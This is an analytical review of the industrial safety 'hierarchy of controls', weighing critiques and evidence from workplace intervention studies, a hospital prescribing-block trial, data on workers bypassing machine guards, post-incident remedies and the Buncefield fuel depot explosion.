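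Liberati and colleagues call this use of the levels promising, so both groups would have a safety team look at each level for ideas. They disagree about how to judge those ideas. Card and colleagues still regard administrative controls as the weakest category, while Liberati and colleagues think an idea's level should not count for or against it.

### Surprises that designers did not plan for

The argument from human adaptability is about hazards that nobody has identified, unlike those discussed so far. In *Making Sure Risks are ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), Brazier and Wise think the principles behind the hierarchy are sound, but note that hardware is dependable only in the situations it was designed for. People's performance varies a lot, which makes them look unreliable but also lets them deal with events that nobody planned for.

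The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel built an approach on this idea. His 2014 book contrasts Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong and treats people mainly as a liability, with Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right and treats people as a source of flexibility. If he is right, a ranking based on how people fail leaves out how they help things go right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make matters worse, because it leaves operators with the tasks that designers found too hard to automate.

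In *Safety-III*, Leveson, an engineer at MIT, replies that Safety-I does not describe what safety engineers do. According to Leveson, these engineers have always kept people in systems, even where automation was possible, because people can respond to the unexpected. Companies automate mostly to save money or work faster. Leveson's example is the single-pilot cockpit, which airlines want and the US aviation regulator is resisting on safety grounds.

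Leveson nevertheless recommends an order much like the hierarchy, and illustrates it with the tubes that carry oxygen, medication and nutrition to patients. The best solution is to use connectors that physically cannot be joined wrongly. Policies on how to connect the tubes come next, because they make mistakes rarer but probably don't eliminate them. The last option is to detect a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. Leveson thinks it is usually safest to provide both prevention and a way to recover.

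Leveson's reply about what engineers believe is only partly convincing. It rests largely on professional experience and doesn't fit well with some official guidance. NIOSH prefers controls that need little from people, and ONR wants automatic protection wherever possible. Hollnagel may be wrong about safety engineering as a whole, but both bodies do treat dependence on people as a weakness.

Leveson is more persuasive about what adaptability requires. Hollnagel writes that people can notice when something is about to go wrong and step in. Leveson answers that they can do so only if the designers have given them a way to learn that a hazardous state exists, accurate information about it while there is still time, and the means to act. The operators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were highly trained, but the 2011 tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and they lost the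 instruments they needed to monitor the reactors. On this view, operators' ability to adapt depends partly on engineering, so a firm cannot simply choose people over equipment.

The two also disagree about restricting what people can do. Hollnagel argues that limiting variation cannot prevent failures, since it would also affect desired outcomes. Leveson calls this an overgeneralisation and gives the example of locked cockpit doors, which keep out attackers. In 2015, such a lock also kept out the captain of a Germanwings aircraft while the co-pilot deliberately flew it into a mountain. Leveson still favours the locks because attacks from the cabin are much more likely than such a case.

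That is probably right, but the argument depends on how likely two particular hazards are, not on the lock's rank as an engineered safeguard. Where designers know the hazard, the case for a device stands. The hierarchy gives no guidance, though, when a device that deals with a known hazard also takes away someone's ability to deal with an unknown one.

### A ranking with mixed types

Brazier addresses some of these problems with a longer list of 13 types of control, giving separate examples for preventing an accident and for limiting its effects. The top six cover inherently safer substances, quantities and processes, simpler processes and systems, and keeping people out of the danger zone. The next six divide the old engineering and administrative levels more finely, and personal protection comes last.

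| Type of control | Example of prevention | What it needs from people when the danger arises |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, permanent | Pipework built for any pressure the process can reach | Nothing |
| Passive, temporary | Removable machine guard | Nothing, if someone has put it back |
| Active | Automatic trip | Nothing |
| Active with human action | Highly managed alarm | The right response to the alarm |
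| Administrative with engineered support | Ordinary process alarm, or a key interlock that fixes the order in which someone works the valves | Running the process, with help from the equipment |
| Administrative | Operating procedure or permit to work | Remembering and following the procedure |

Like ONR's category for equipment that an operator starts by hand, the mixed types cover safeguards that are part machine and part person. They also change the ranking. Under the simple scheme, an interlock is an engineering control and ranks above anything that relies on a human response, but in Brazier's list the key interlock ranks below the highly managed alarm. An analyst couldn't place the key interlock from its name alone and would have to look at how each safeguard works. The interlock only constrains a person who is already operating the valves, while the alarm needs a detailed reliability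 assessment.

Brazier concedes much of the objection about quality in the longer list, which puts an alarm in one of two types according to how thoroughly the firm has assessed it, and separates trips with a safety integrity rating from those without. An analyst therefore has to know a good deal about a safeguard before placing it. The general preference for automation remains, but Brazier gives no failure rates for the 13 types, so the finer order rests on engineering judgement.

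The list is less help with the objections about fit and upkeep. The high-level trip on the Buncefield tank would have ranked the same before and after the maintenance error. Brazier's account of the accident covers these matters in the commentary, where the type of control explains rather little. After a confused shift handover, the operators did not know that the tank was filling. Its level gauge was known to stick, and the control system had no overview display, so they had to choose which tanks to watch. With no leak detection, they learned of the spill when members of the public telephoned. They could not shut the pipeline themselves and had to ask the pipeline's operators to do it. They lacked both the information and the direct control that a human safeguard needs under Leveson's conditions.

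### A default order, open to exceptions

Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that the critics are attacking a more rigid rule than anyone proposes. Laughery and Wogalter describe the hierarchy as a preference based on what is likely to be most effective, which does not rule anything out. A firm that fences off a power station, for example, should still hang a warning sign on the fence. *Hierarchy of control*, guidance from the UK's National Fire Chiefs Council, tells planners to consider the levels in order "rather than implementing the easiest measure". Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the hierarchy a useful rule of thumb, not a scientific principle.

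The defenders also accept exceptions. Petrucci has often seen workers remove physical guards that got in their way, and thinks a sensor that detects people is more effective in many of these cases, although it ranks lower on Petrucci's list. Petrucci also counts well-trained, careful workers among the best protections against machine injuries, but says they are no excuse for leaving out other safeguards. Laughery and Wogalter add that a redesign may create a new hazard. Banning chlorofluorocarbons as a propellant in hair spray helped protect the ozone layer but made the spray more dangerous to its users.

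Another of their examples suggests that exceptions can be abused. A car passenger who reclines the seat too far loses the protection of the shoulder belt. Manufacturers could limit how far the seat reclines, or fit an interlock that stops the car being driven with the seat down. Nearly all of them put a warning in the owner's manual instead, and studies have found that most people are unaware of the danger. The manufacturers' reasons were that customers like the feature and that a tired driver can stop and lie back. But the interlock would also let a tired driver park and rest, so the second reason counts only against limiting the recline. A firm would find the warning hard to defend if it had to justify each step down the hierarchy, but might find it easier if it only had to show that a warning suited the hazard.

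This is a good argument for keeping a default order, and it answers the objection about quality if people use the levels only to decide what to consider first. But people often use them for more than that. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of incident investigations in mental healthcare, uses them to grade how effective the recommended measures are. The objection still applies to that use, because a good simulation exercise and a dull lecture get the same grade.

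The objection about fit still holds in a weaker form. By allowing exceptions, defenders of the hierarchy accept that fit matters, but they give examples of when to depart from the order and no general rule, so the analyst still has to work out how each safeguard would act on the hazard. The hierarchy doesn't account for upkeep at any level, and reordering the levels wouldn't fix that. The argument from adaptability still holds for events that nobody foresaw. It supports keeping people in the system with good information and the power to intervene, but it gives little support to relying on them for a hazard that a simple, well-maintained device could handle.

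## Whether engineered safeguards prevent more harm

The hierarchy is a useful default only if measures near the top usually prevent more harm than those near the bottom. Failure probabilities alone can't show this, because a reliable device may guard against the wrong hazard or go unused, so researchers have to count injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell Collaboration systematic review of 100 studies that tested 120 measures. They concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially when workers do not have to decide whether to use them.

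### A hundred studies of workplace safety

Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, which assigned the measure at random. Another 30 compared groups with and without the measure, before and after it was introduced. The other 54 followed injury figures over time, often with no comparison group. Dyreborg and colleagues rated the evidence on 42% of the measures as low quality. Their search ended in July 2015, so the review omits more than eleven years of research.

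Many of the 120 measures were for hospitals. Twenty aimed to prevent needlestick injuries, and another 20 aimed to prevent strains, mostly from lifting patients. Only four studies covered deaths, and none tested an engineering control by itself in construction.

The review reports most results as odds ratios. A value below 1 means fewer injuries than in the comparison group, and 0.5 means roughly half as many if injuries are rare. The range in brackets shows values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

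| Measure and length of follow-up | Odds ratio | Type of study | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Controlled, not randomised | Strong |
| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | One randomised trial | Strong |
| Teaching, up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Controlled, not randomised | Limited |
| Training in driving skills, 1 to 3 years | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) | One controlled study | Limited |
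| Enforcement of safety law, 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | Controlled, not randomised | Moderate |
| Enforcement of safety law, 1 to 3 years | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | One randomised trial | Moderate |

Each grade covers all the evidence on a measure over that period. A "strong" grade requires at least three high-quality studies with results in the same direction, but it indicates little about the size of the effect. Dyreborg and colleagues call the effect of engineering controls moderate over the first three years, and find only limited evidence of a small effect after that.

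The review's figures for enforcement are inconsistent. TheRESULT is 0.93 in the text but 0.95 in the summary table, and for follow-up beyond three years it is 0.77 in the text but 0.96 in the table. Dyreborg and colleagues judge that enforcement has little or no effect, but point out that even a small effect could prevent many injuries when a law covers millions of workers.

### How much the averages can bear

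The odds ratio of 0.28 for engineering controls is less decisive than it looks, because combining just two of the studies reproduces it. One tested a redesigned container for used needles, and the other a safer knife for opening boxes. The combined figure uses the needle study's result for injuries linked to the containers, which fell by about 80%. Total injuries from needles and other sharps fell by only about 15% in that study, and using that result instead would raise the combined odds ratio to about 0.84.

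Both counts are valid. The narrow count is the right test of a better container, because the container can't prevent an injury at the bedside. But behavioural programmes often aim to reduce all injuries at once, as Dyreborg and colleagues note. A comparison therefore favours the device if it judges the device on one hazard and the programme on all of them.

Some comparisons within a single industry are more persuasive. Logging companies in West Virginia that replaced some chainsaw work with tree-felling machines had far fewer injuries than the rest of the state's industry, with an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14–0.52). A programme of training, site visits and incentives for loggers in the same state had no visible effect, with an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44–2.27). The companies that bought machines may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the gap is large. The study of box knives also tested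 a 15-minute training session, which had an odds ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.51 for the new knife, though the study was too small to rule out chance for either.

Legislation shows a similar contrast. After a US law required hospitals to use safer needle devices, needlestick injuries fell by about a third. A US rule that required training in surface mines produced no convincing reduction in injuries. Both were legal requirements, so the difference in results probably comes from what they made employers do.

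The finding that safeguards work better when they don't depend on workers' decisions has weaker support. In two hospital studies, needlestick injuries fell by 80% and 51% after safer devices replaced the old ones. At a Texas hospital that left the old ones available, injuries fell by 22%. Mobile lifts for moving patients were associated with fewer injuries at one hospital and no change at another, and staff at both made little use of them. These cases fit the finding, but when Dyreborg and colleagues pooled the studies that followed injuries over time, the odds ratio was 0.58 for devices that work without a decision and nearly the same, 0.55, for those that need one. They also classified a study of ceiling lifts both ways, as independent of human behaviour in one place and as dependent on workers' choices in another.

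Their category of engineering controls is also broader than NIOSH's. It includes double gloves for surgeons and a new protective uniform for New York firefighters, both of which NIOSH would call protective equipment. Some of the evidence for engineering controls is therefore evidence for protective equipment, the bottom level of the hierarchy. The gloves reduced the odds of a perforation by two-thirds. The firefighters suffered far fewer leg burns, but their head burns also fell by 40%, which the uniform cannot explain.

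The review has very little on the administrative measures that matter most in a control room. It classes only two interventions as administrative controls and grades the evidence on them as insufficient. Training and coaching have been studied more, so the review mainly shows that devices do better than attempts to change individual workers' knowledge and habits. Whether devices do better than a well-designed second check or close supervision remains open.

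Some human measures did well. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways to cut road accidents among its drivers, each against a matched comparison group. The odds ratio for accidents, where a figure below 1 favours the measure, was 0.53 for group discussions, 0.60 for driver training and 0.72 for a group bonus for avoiding accidents. It was 1.39 for a safety campaign, though this could be chance. The discussions may have worked partly because management had agreed to act on the drivers' suggestions, and the bonus may have discouraged people from reporting accidents.

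A Norwegian metalworking site had an even larger success with protective equipment. It made eye protection compulsory and gave offenders two warnings before dismissing them. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but a sustained fall of 93% is unlikely to be due to chance. It also required stricter enforcement than many employers would attempt.

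On balance, the review supports the hierarchy's preference for engineered devices on average, especially over training alone, but it gives no reliable figure for how much better they are. Firms need not choose one or the other, since programmes that combined devices with training or new procedures also tended to reduce injuries.

### Cooling the worker instead of the workplace

A measure from the bottom of the hierarchy can protect workers from heat better than one from the middle. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* (Morris, Jay and colleagues, 2020) drew on 36 systematic reviews to compare ways of protecting people who work in hot conditions. It ranked cooling the surroundings as the most effective. Cooling garments, a form of protective equipment, came second, ahead of physical fitness and gradual adaptation to heat.

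The order depends on where people work. On a scale from 0 to 3, air conditioning scores 3.0 in ideal conditions, such as a small room, but only 0.75 in the worst, such as outdoors. Garments cooled by air or liquid score 3.0 at best and 2.3 at worst. The objection about fit applies here because air conditioning has to cool the air around the worker, which is impractical for someone like a roofer, while a cooled garment moves with its wearer.

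The choice of safeguard also depends on cost and feasibility. Morris and colleagues rate the cooled garments as expensive and disruptive, and give liquid-cooled ones the worst possible score for feasibility outdoors. Among administrative controls, long-term adaptation to heat scores 2.9 at best and 2.6 at worst, and rest breaks score 1.3 in any setting. Morris and colleagues count both as free, though employers may lose production during breaks.

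The evidence is limited because most of the 36 reviews dealt only with physical performance, usually in athletes, and the underlying studies averaged about 12 participants. They measured outcomes such as body temperature, heart rate and endurance, but did not count cases of heatstroke. Morris and colleagues also based some of the scores on their own judgement. The top score for air conditioning is not based on a meta-analysis, although the score for the garments is. The exact ranking could easily change, but air conditioning would still fail outdoors for the same reason.

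### A block on a dangerous prescription

In the heat example, the engineering control may be too weak. A different problem arises when a safeguard causes harm by working as intended.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they ran with colleagues at two Philadelphia hospitals. It compared two safeguards against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Under the usual safeguard, a pharmacist telephoned any clinician who had ordered both. The new safeguard was a nearly hard stop, in which the prescribing software blocked the order for the second drug and displayed a message to discontinue the first or, if the antibiotic was urgently needed, call the pharmacy. Clinicians could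 also override the block by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or the telephone call, a rare direct test of an engineered safeguard against a human one. They counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57% for the 194 orders that were blocked and 13.5% for the 148 orders in the telephone group that would have triggered the block. After adjustment, clinicians who met the block had about 88% lower odds of reordering.

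The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the software's advantage. The block appeared at once, whereas if a pharmacist called after fifteen minutes and changed the clinician's mind, the change would not have been counted. Even so, the gap between the groups is so wide that the time limit probably does not explain all of it. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a difference remained at the end.

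The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months, because the block had interfered with the treatment of four of the 52 patients it affected. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. In the four patients' records, the researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

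The board had originally had the opposite concern about the trial. It was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm. Answering that would require a count of the serious bleeds it prevented, which Strom and Schinnar say would need a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. The trial measured prescriptions, and the engineered safeguard clearly did better on that measure, but a safeguard can improve prescriptions without improving patients' health.

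A pharmacist can ask why a patient needs both drugs. The software allowed an exception for only one good reason, which clinicians used for just seven of the blocks. In all other cases, they had to telephone. When the results came out, Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, had gone back to relying on pharmacists' calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason. A designer could add more exceptions to the software, but each one makes the block easier to bypass.

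Harm of this kind may be uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found better prescribing, and that most of those that followed patients found benefits for them too. It singles out one harmful result besides the Philadelphia trial, from a study in which surgical infections rose after staff began receiving an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. But a study that counts only prescriptions cannot detect a patient who went without a drug. The Philadelphia team found its four cases because it looked for them every month.

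### Guards that workers bypass

People in factories can often disable a safeguard that gets in their way. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied this for Germany's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveying about 1,000 safety experts and examining about 200 machines in detail. The experts estimated that workers in metalworking firms had permanently bypassed 14% of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%, according to *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, an English account by team members Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006).

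The insurers' federation, DGUV, repeated the survey with 839 respondents between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimate that workers bypass safeguards on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17%. The total is almost 40% in wood and metal firms.

It is hard to tell whether bypassing has become less common. Most of DGUV's respondents thought it had over the previous ten years, but their estimate for wood and metal firms is no lower than the 37% estimated in 2006. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the earlier one is a share of devices and the later one a share of machines. Both are also guesses by people who work in safety, and DGUV found many of its respondents through trade fairs and social media. Counting bypassed guards at a random sample of factories might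 give quite different numbers.

Studies agree more on why workers bypass safeguards than on how common bypassing is. Lüken and colleagues drew on 202 cases in which inspectors described a bypassed safeguard and the operator could comment. Workers often bypassed guards while setting up a machine or looking for a fault, and a major reason was that they could not see the process properly with the guard in place. Bypassing could also speed up the work, and in many cases the worker faced no consequences. Operators rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did. In some cases, the job could not be done with the safeguard working. DGUV's respondents likewise named fault-finding most often (63%), followed by setting up (52%) and repair (51%).

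Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most bypassing of safeguards to the machine's protective design. If a safeguard makes cleaning or set-up difficult, operators come to see it as harassment. This moves much of the responsibility from the worker to the designer, and suggests that designers should provide a safe mode for each task the machine needs, such as slow movement with the guard open while a technician watches.

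Workers defeat some kinds of safeguard more often than others. Among DGUV's respondents, 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked gates, and 32% said the same of fixed guards. Only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which get in the way less. This fits Petrucci's experience that a sensor can protect people better than a physical guard that ranks above it in the hierarchy.

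Supervision also matters. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where managers tolerated the practice in at least some circumstances, compared with 23% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also stop objecting where awkward machines have already made it routine. Either way, keeping an interlock working depends partly on administrative controls, which rank below it in the hierarchy.

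A quarter of the respondents said that bypassing had caused an accident at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassing. This number is best read as a rough indication, because an opinion survey could not establish it on its own. Permanent bypassing is especially dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it. A technician who opens an interlocked gate may expect the machine to stop, and may reach in sooner than they would with no gate.

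Bypassing also undermines the reliability figures that favour devices. A switch with a failure probability of 0.005 fails one-twentieth as often as an operator who misses one alarm in ten, but only if nobody disables it. If workers have permanently disabled one such switch in ten, the average failure probability across all of them is at least 0.1, no better than the operator's. DGUV's estimate concerns factory machines, and a petrol depot may be stricter about bypassing. Still, a firm that wants to claim 0.005 for an interlock needs to know how often someone has wedged it open. A technician's test every six months may not reveal this if workers remove the wedge beforehand.

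## Which remedies are chosen after accidents

Where researchers have counted the remedies chosen after accidents, most are administrative, such as new procedures or training courses. If the hierarchy of controls guided these choices, most would be new devices or redesigned equipment. An accident is a good opportunity to introduce such engineered safeguards, since investigators have just worked out what went wrong and managers are under pressure to act.

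### How the ranking reaches an investigation

Investigators may learn the ranking in training, find it on a form that grades their recommendations, or hear it from a regulator who asks why they did not choose a higher-ranked remedy. American hospitals have the most explicit version. In 2001 the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted NIOSH's hierarchy into an "action hierarchy" with three grades. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) included it in a full method for investigating medical accidents. A root cause analysis (RCA) is an investigation into the underlying causes of the immediate mistake. The 2 stands for a second A, "action", because the purpose is to prevent the next accident.

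| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device; one model of medication pump throughout the hospital; fewer steps in a process; leaders who take part in safety evaluations |
| Intermediate | Two nurses who each calculate a dose independently; extra staff at busy times; computer alerts about drug interactions; checklists; simulation training with refreshers |
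| Weaker | A second person who reviews the first one's calculation; warning labels; a new policy; ordinary training |

The grades depend on how much a measure relies on people remembering to do something correctly, not on how automated it is, so a computer alert gets the same grade as a checklist. Involvement by leaders is graded as stronger, although NIOSH's scheme would class it as an administrative control. The scale partly answers the complaint that the hierarchy ignores quality, since it ranks a simulation exercise above a lecture. It also ranks two independent calculations above a single calculation that someone else reviews, which fits the arithmetic on checkers who trust each other.

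A team of four to six people carries out the review. The Foundation recommends including someone who knows the method well, and suggests adding engineers, IT staff or pharmacists because they tend to think in terms of systems. The team is not allowed to give "human error" as a root cause. Retraining the nurse who made a mistake doesn't stop the next nurse in the same position from making it, and staff who remember the accident eventually leave.

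Each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action, and the Foundation treats a review without one as a sign that the process is failing. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or refuses each action, and should explain any refusal to the team. One suggested yearly measure is the percentage of actions that are stronger or intermediate. The Minnesota Department of Health goes further and wants a strong or intermediate action for every cause. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, also warns in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* that training and new policies are rarely enough by themselves.

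These rules make it hard to respond to an accident with retraining alone, but a team can meet the minimum without installing a device, by adding a checklist or an extra member of staff. The scheme therefore discourages the weakest remedies more than it encourages automation.

### What the counts show

Card, Ward and Clarkson's systematic review of root cause analyses in healthcare provides the broadest figures. According to Liberati and colleagues, 78% of the measures it covered were administrative and only 3.3% eliminated the hazard.

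Liberati and colleagues found much the same in the 42 measures planned by the four British hospital teams they studied. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, in which a hospital replaced three kinds of device for preventing blood clots with one standard device. The teams were looking for hazards in advance rather than responding to accidents, and they had training in the method and time set aside for it. The rush to respond after an accident therefore cannot be the whole reason that hospitals choose administrative measures. Only three of the administrative measures were training, while 20 changed how a ward organised its care or who did which job.

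*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) tests whether a better method of investigation leads to stronger remedies. An English mental-health trust had switched from root cause analysis to systems-based investigation, which examines how tasks, equipment, staffing and the organisation affect one another. The researchers compared seven reports of each kind. The newer reports scored higher for their systems approach and the quality of their recommendations, though the scoring tool was designed for the new method. But 89% of their recommendations were administrative, compared with 82% in the older reports. In both groups, the most common recommendation was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

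The rise from 82% to 89% could easily be due to chance. The incidents also differed, since all seven systems-based investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, whereas the older ones included a medication error and a decline in a patient's physical health. Design controls increased from eight to 14, but the percentages don't show this because the total number of recommendations more than doubled. A hospital that adds a useful device and ten reminders has a worse percentage than one that adds only the device, but its patients may be no less safe.

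The pattern in construction is somewhat different. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact of…*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) followed 12 well-regarded safety coordinators on Danish building projects for 107 working days. They recorded every safety measure the coordinators got others to adopt and every one others refused.

| Study | Setting | Measures | Administrative | Engineering or design | Substitution or elimination |
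|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberati and colleagues | Search for hazards in hospitals | 42 | 83% | 14% | 2% |
| *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, older reports | Mental-health incidents | 57 | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, newer reports | Mental-health incidents | 136 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Ajslev and colleagues | Everyday work on building projects | 280 | 54% | 35% | 4% |

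Protective equipment makes up the remaining 7.5% in the Danish study. The study's figures depend heavily on how measures are classified and counted. Ajslev and colleagues included logistics plans and written procedures for tasks such as crane work under engineering, and reclassifying those 21 measures would reduce the engineering share to about 28%. But 64 of the administrative measures were safety meetings and site walks, and the study counted any resulting railing or walkway separately. Without the meetings and walks, engineering measures would outnumber administrative ones by 98 to 87. However the measures are sorted, only ten of the 280 removed a hazard or replaced it with a lesser one.

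The hospital figures have a similar problem, because checklists, extra staff and standard handovers count as administrative on the scale used in the mental-health study but as intermediate on the Veterans Affairs scale. A hospital could therefore meet the Foundation's minimum in every review even if nine in ten of its remedies were administrative on the mental-health study's scale.

None of these studies compares organisations that use the ranking with similar ones that don't, so they can't show how much difference the ranking makes. The share of engineered remedies might have been even lower without it. In the experiment by Card and colleagues, prompts based on the ranking's levels raised the share of ideas that were not administrative, but participants only had to think of remedies, not pay for them or persuade anyone to install them.

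### Why so few remedies are engineered

The Danish data give only limited support to the obvious explanation that managers turn down the expensive proposals. The coordinators proposed 124 engineering measures, counting both successes and refusals, and 26 of them (21%) were refused. Of their 187 administrative proposals, 36 (19%) were refused. More strikingly, only 15 of their 351 proposals were for substitution or elimination, which rank higher, and five of those were refused.

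Ajslev and colleagues suspect that experienced coordinators know what they are likely to get and seldom ask for more. That is plausible, but it is an inference from what the coordinators did not say. Timing may matter as much, since about 60% of the observed days fell in the construction phase, when others had already settled most of the design.

Safety staff also have little authority over design. The coordinators were refused most often when they tried to write procedures for managing safety into the design documents, succeeding six times and failing 11 times. One coordinator asked for, but did not get, a cooling system quiet enough that people nearby wouldn't need hearing protection. Hospital investigators probably face a similar limit. A ward can rewrite its own policy, but it can't redesign a manufacturer's pump, and someone more senior decides whether to replace every pump in the building.

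Time pressure also favours administrative measures. The Foundation wants a review finished within 45 days and accepts weaker actions as a stopgap until stronger ones are ready. This is sensible, since patients need some protection in the meantime, but the stopgap may become permanent once attention moves elsewhere. None of these studies followed remedies for long enough to show whether this happens.

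Cost presumably affects which controls employers choose, but they do not always calculate it. In *Noise risk assessments within the adequately controlled and reasonably practicable philosophies*, Rikhotso, Morodi and Masekameni (2023) examined records from 21 South African plants run by four companies. The country's noise regulations set out a hierarchy of controls and let employers weigh cost against risk. The records of 18 plants included administrative controls. The study's tables list engineering controls for only five plants, although according to its text, three of the four companies omitted them entirely. These employers may have been right that quieter machinery was too expensive, but none of their assessments included a cost analysis.

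The way accidents are investigated can also lead to procedural remedies. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* argues that investigators tend to compare what staff did with what the policy required. Any difference then looks like a failure to comply, and the natural remedy is to restate the policy. An investigator who asked why the policy was hard to follow on a busy shift might find something to redesign.

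Some hazards offer less scope for redesign, especially in mental-health care, where patients make their own decisions. Devices can still help, such as the researchers' example of door-top alarms, which guard against hanging. But no device could replace most of what a community nurse does to keep a patient safe. A high share of administrative measures in that setting may partly reflect the work itself, so it would be weak evidence that investigators had ignored the hierarchy.

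### How the Buncefield tank overflowed

After the Buncefield explosion, the preference for automation did prevail. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, sets out the causes. The Authority consists of the regulators who jointly enforce Britain's rules on major accident hazards. In England, these are the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency.

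On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver petrol to Tank 912. At 3.05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The petrol kept rising, but the control-room screen showed a constant level, and the three alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves automatically, but it did neither. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and shortly after 6.00 the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

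The Competent Authority blames the switch's design and supply as well as its maintenance. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The supplier did not make this clear, and the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After a routine test, the lever could be left in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

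The operators had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow. That would have been enough time to stop the delivery if they had known about the problem, but much of the system worked against them:

- The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it without recording a fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.
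- Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in seven days, and relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling.
- An emergency stop button on their screen had never worked, and several of them did not know this.
- Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

Courts later convicted five companies, whose fines and costs came to £9.5 million, according to the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025). The sentencing judge said the failings had less to do with cutting costs than with "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

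### What the investigators asked for

People could draw opposite lessons from this accident. The operators lost track of a tank, which is a reason to automate. But the depot already had an automatic trip, which failed because people had not understood or maintained it.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for every large petrol depot to have a high-integrity system that stops a tank from overfilling without any human action and is physically and electrically separate from the level gauge. This went further than existing standards, which generally did not require automatic protection at staffed sites. A joint task group of regulators and industry had earlier asked for reliable shutdown but had not insisted that it be automatic.

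The Board argued mainly that an automatic trip avoids a common-cause failure. The same operators watch the gauge and answer the high-level alarm, so one distraction can defeat both safeguards. The Board added that firms can test, inspect and audit an automatic system with more confidence than a manual one.

This is a good argument for having an automatic layer alongside the human one, but it only partly explains Buncefield, because the trip there was automatic and separate from the gauge. That trip was not maintained by people who knew how it worked.

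The Board asked operators to review their maintenance systems as a priority and to test every part of the overfill protection often enough to keep it as reliable as they claimed. It also wanted equipment that was easier to maintain. A simple level switch inside a tank can be fully tested only by filling the tank to the danger level, which firms are reluctant to do. The Board therefore encouraged the industry to use sensors that detect their own faults, and to consider mounting the sensor in a small external tank where technicians could test it safely.

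The last seven of the 25 recommendations cover human factors, organisation, leadership and learning from incidents. The Board asked the industry to define the responsibilities of control-room operators, including in automated systems, and to give operators the information they need to detect and diagnose problems. It wanted standards for training, workload, staffing, supervision and contractor competence. It also wanted the depot receiving the fuel to have ultimate control over filling, so that its staff could stop a delivery without telephoning someone elsewhere. That recommendation requires engineering work, but it strengthens the human safeguard.

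The official follow-up to Buncefield included both engineered and human safeguards. HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* credits the Process Safety Leadership Group's 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, with new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown. The 2009 report has a 13-page appendix on automatic overfill protection and a 55-page appendix on managing operations and human factors. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the recommendations, which added an engineered safeguard and gave the people around it much more to do.

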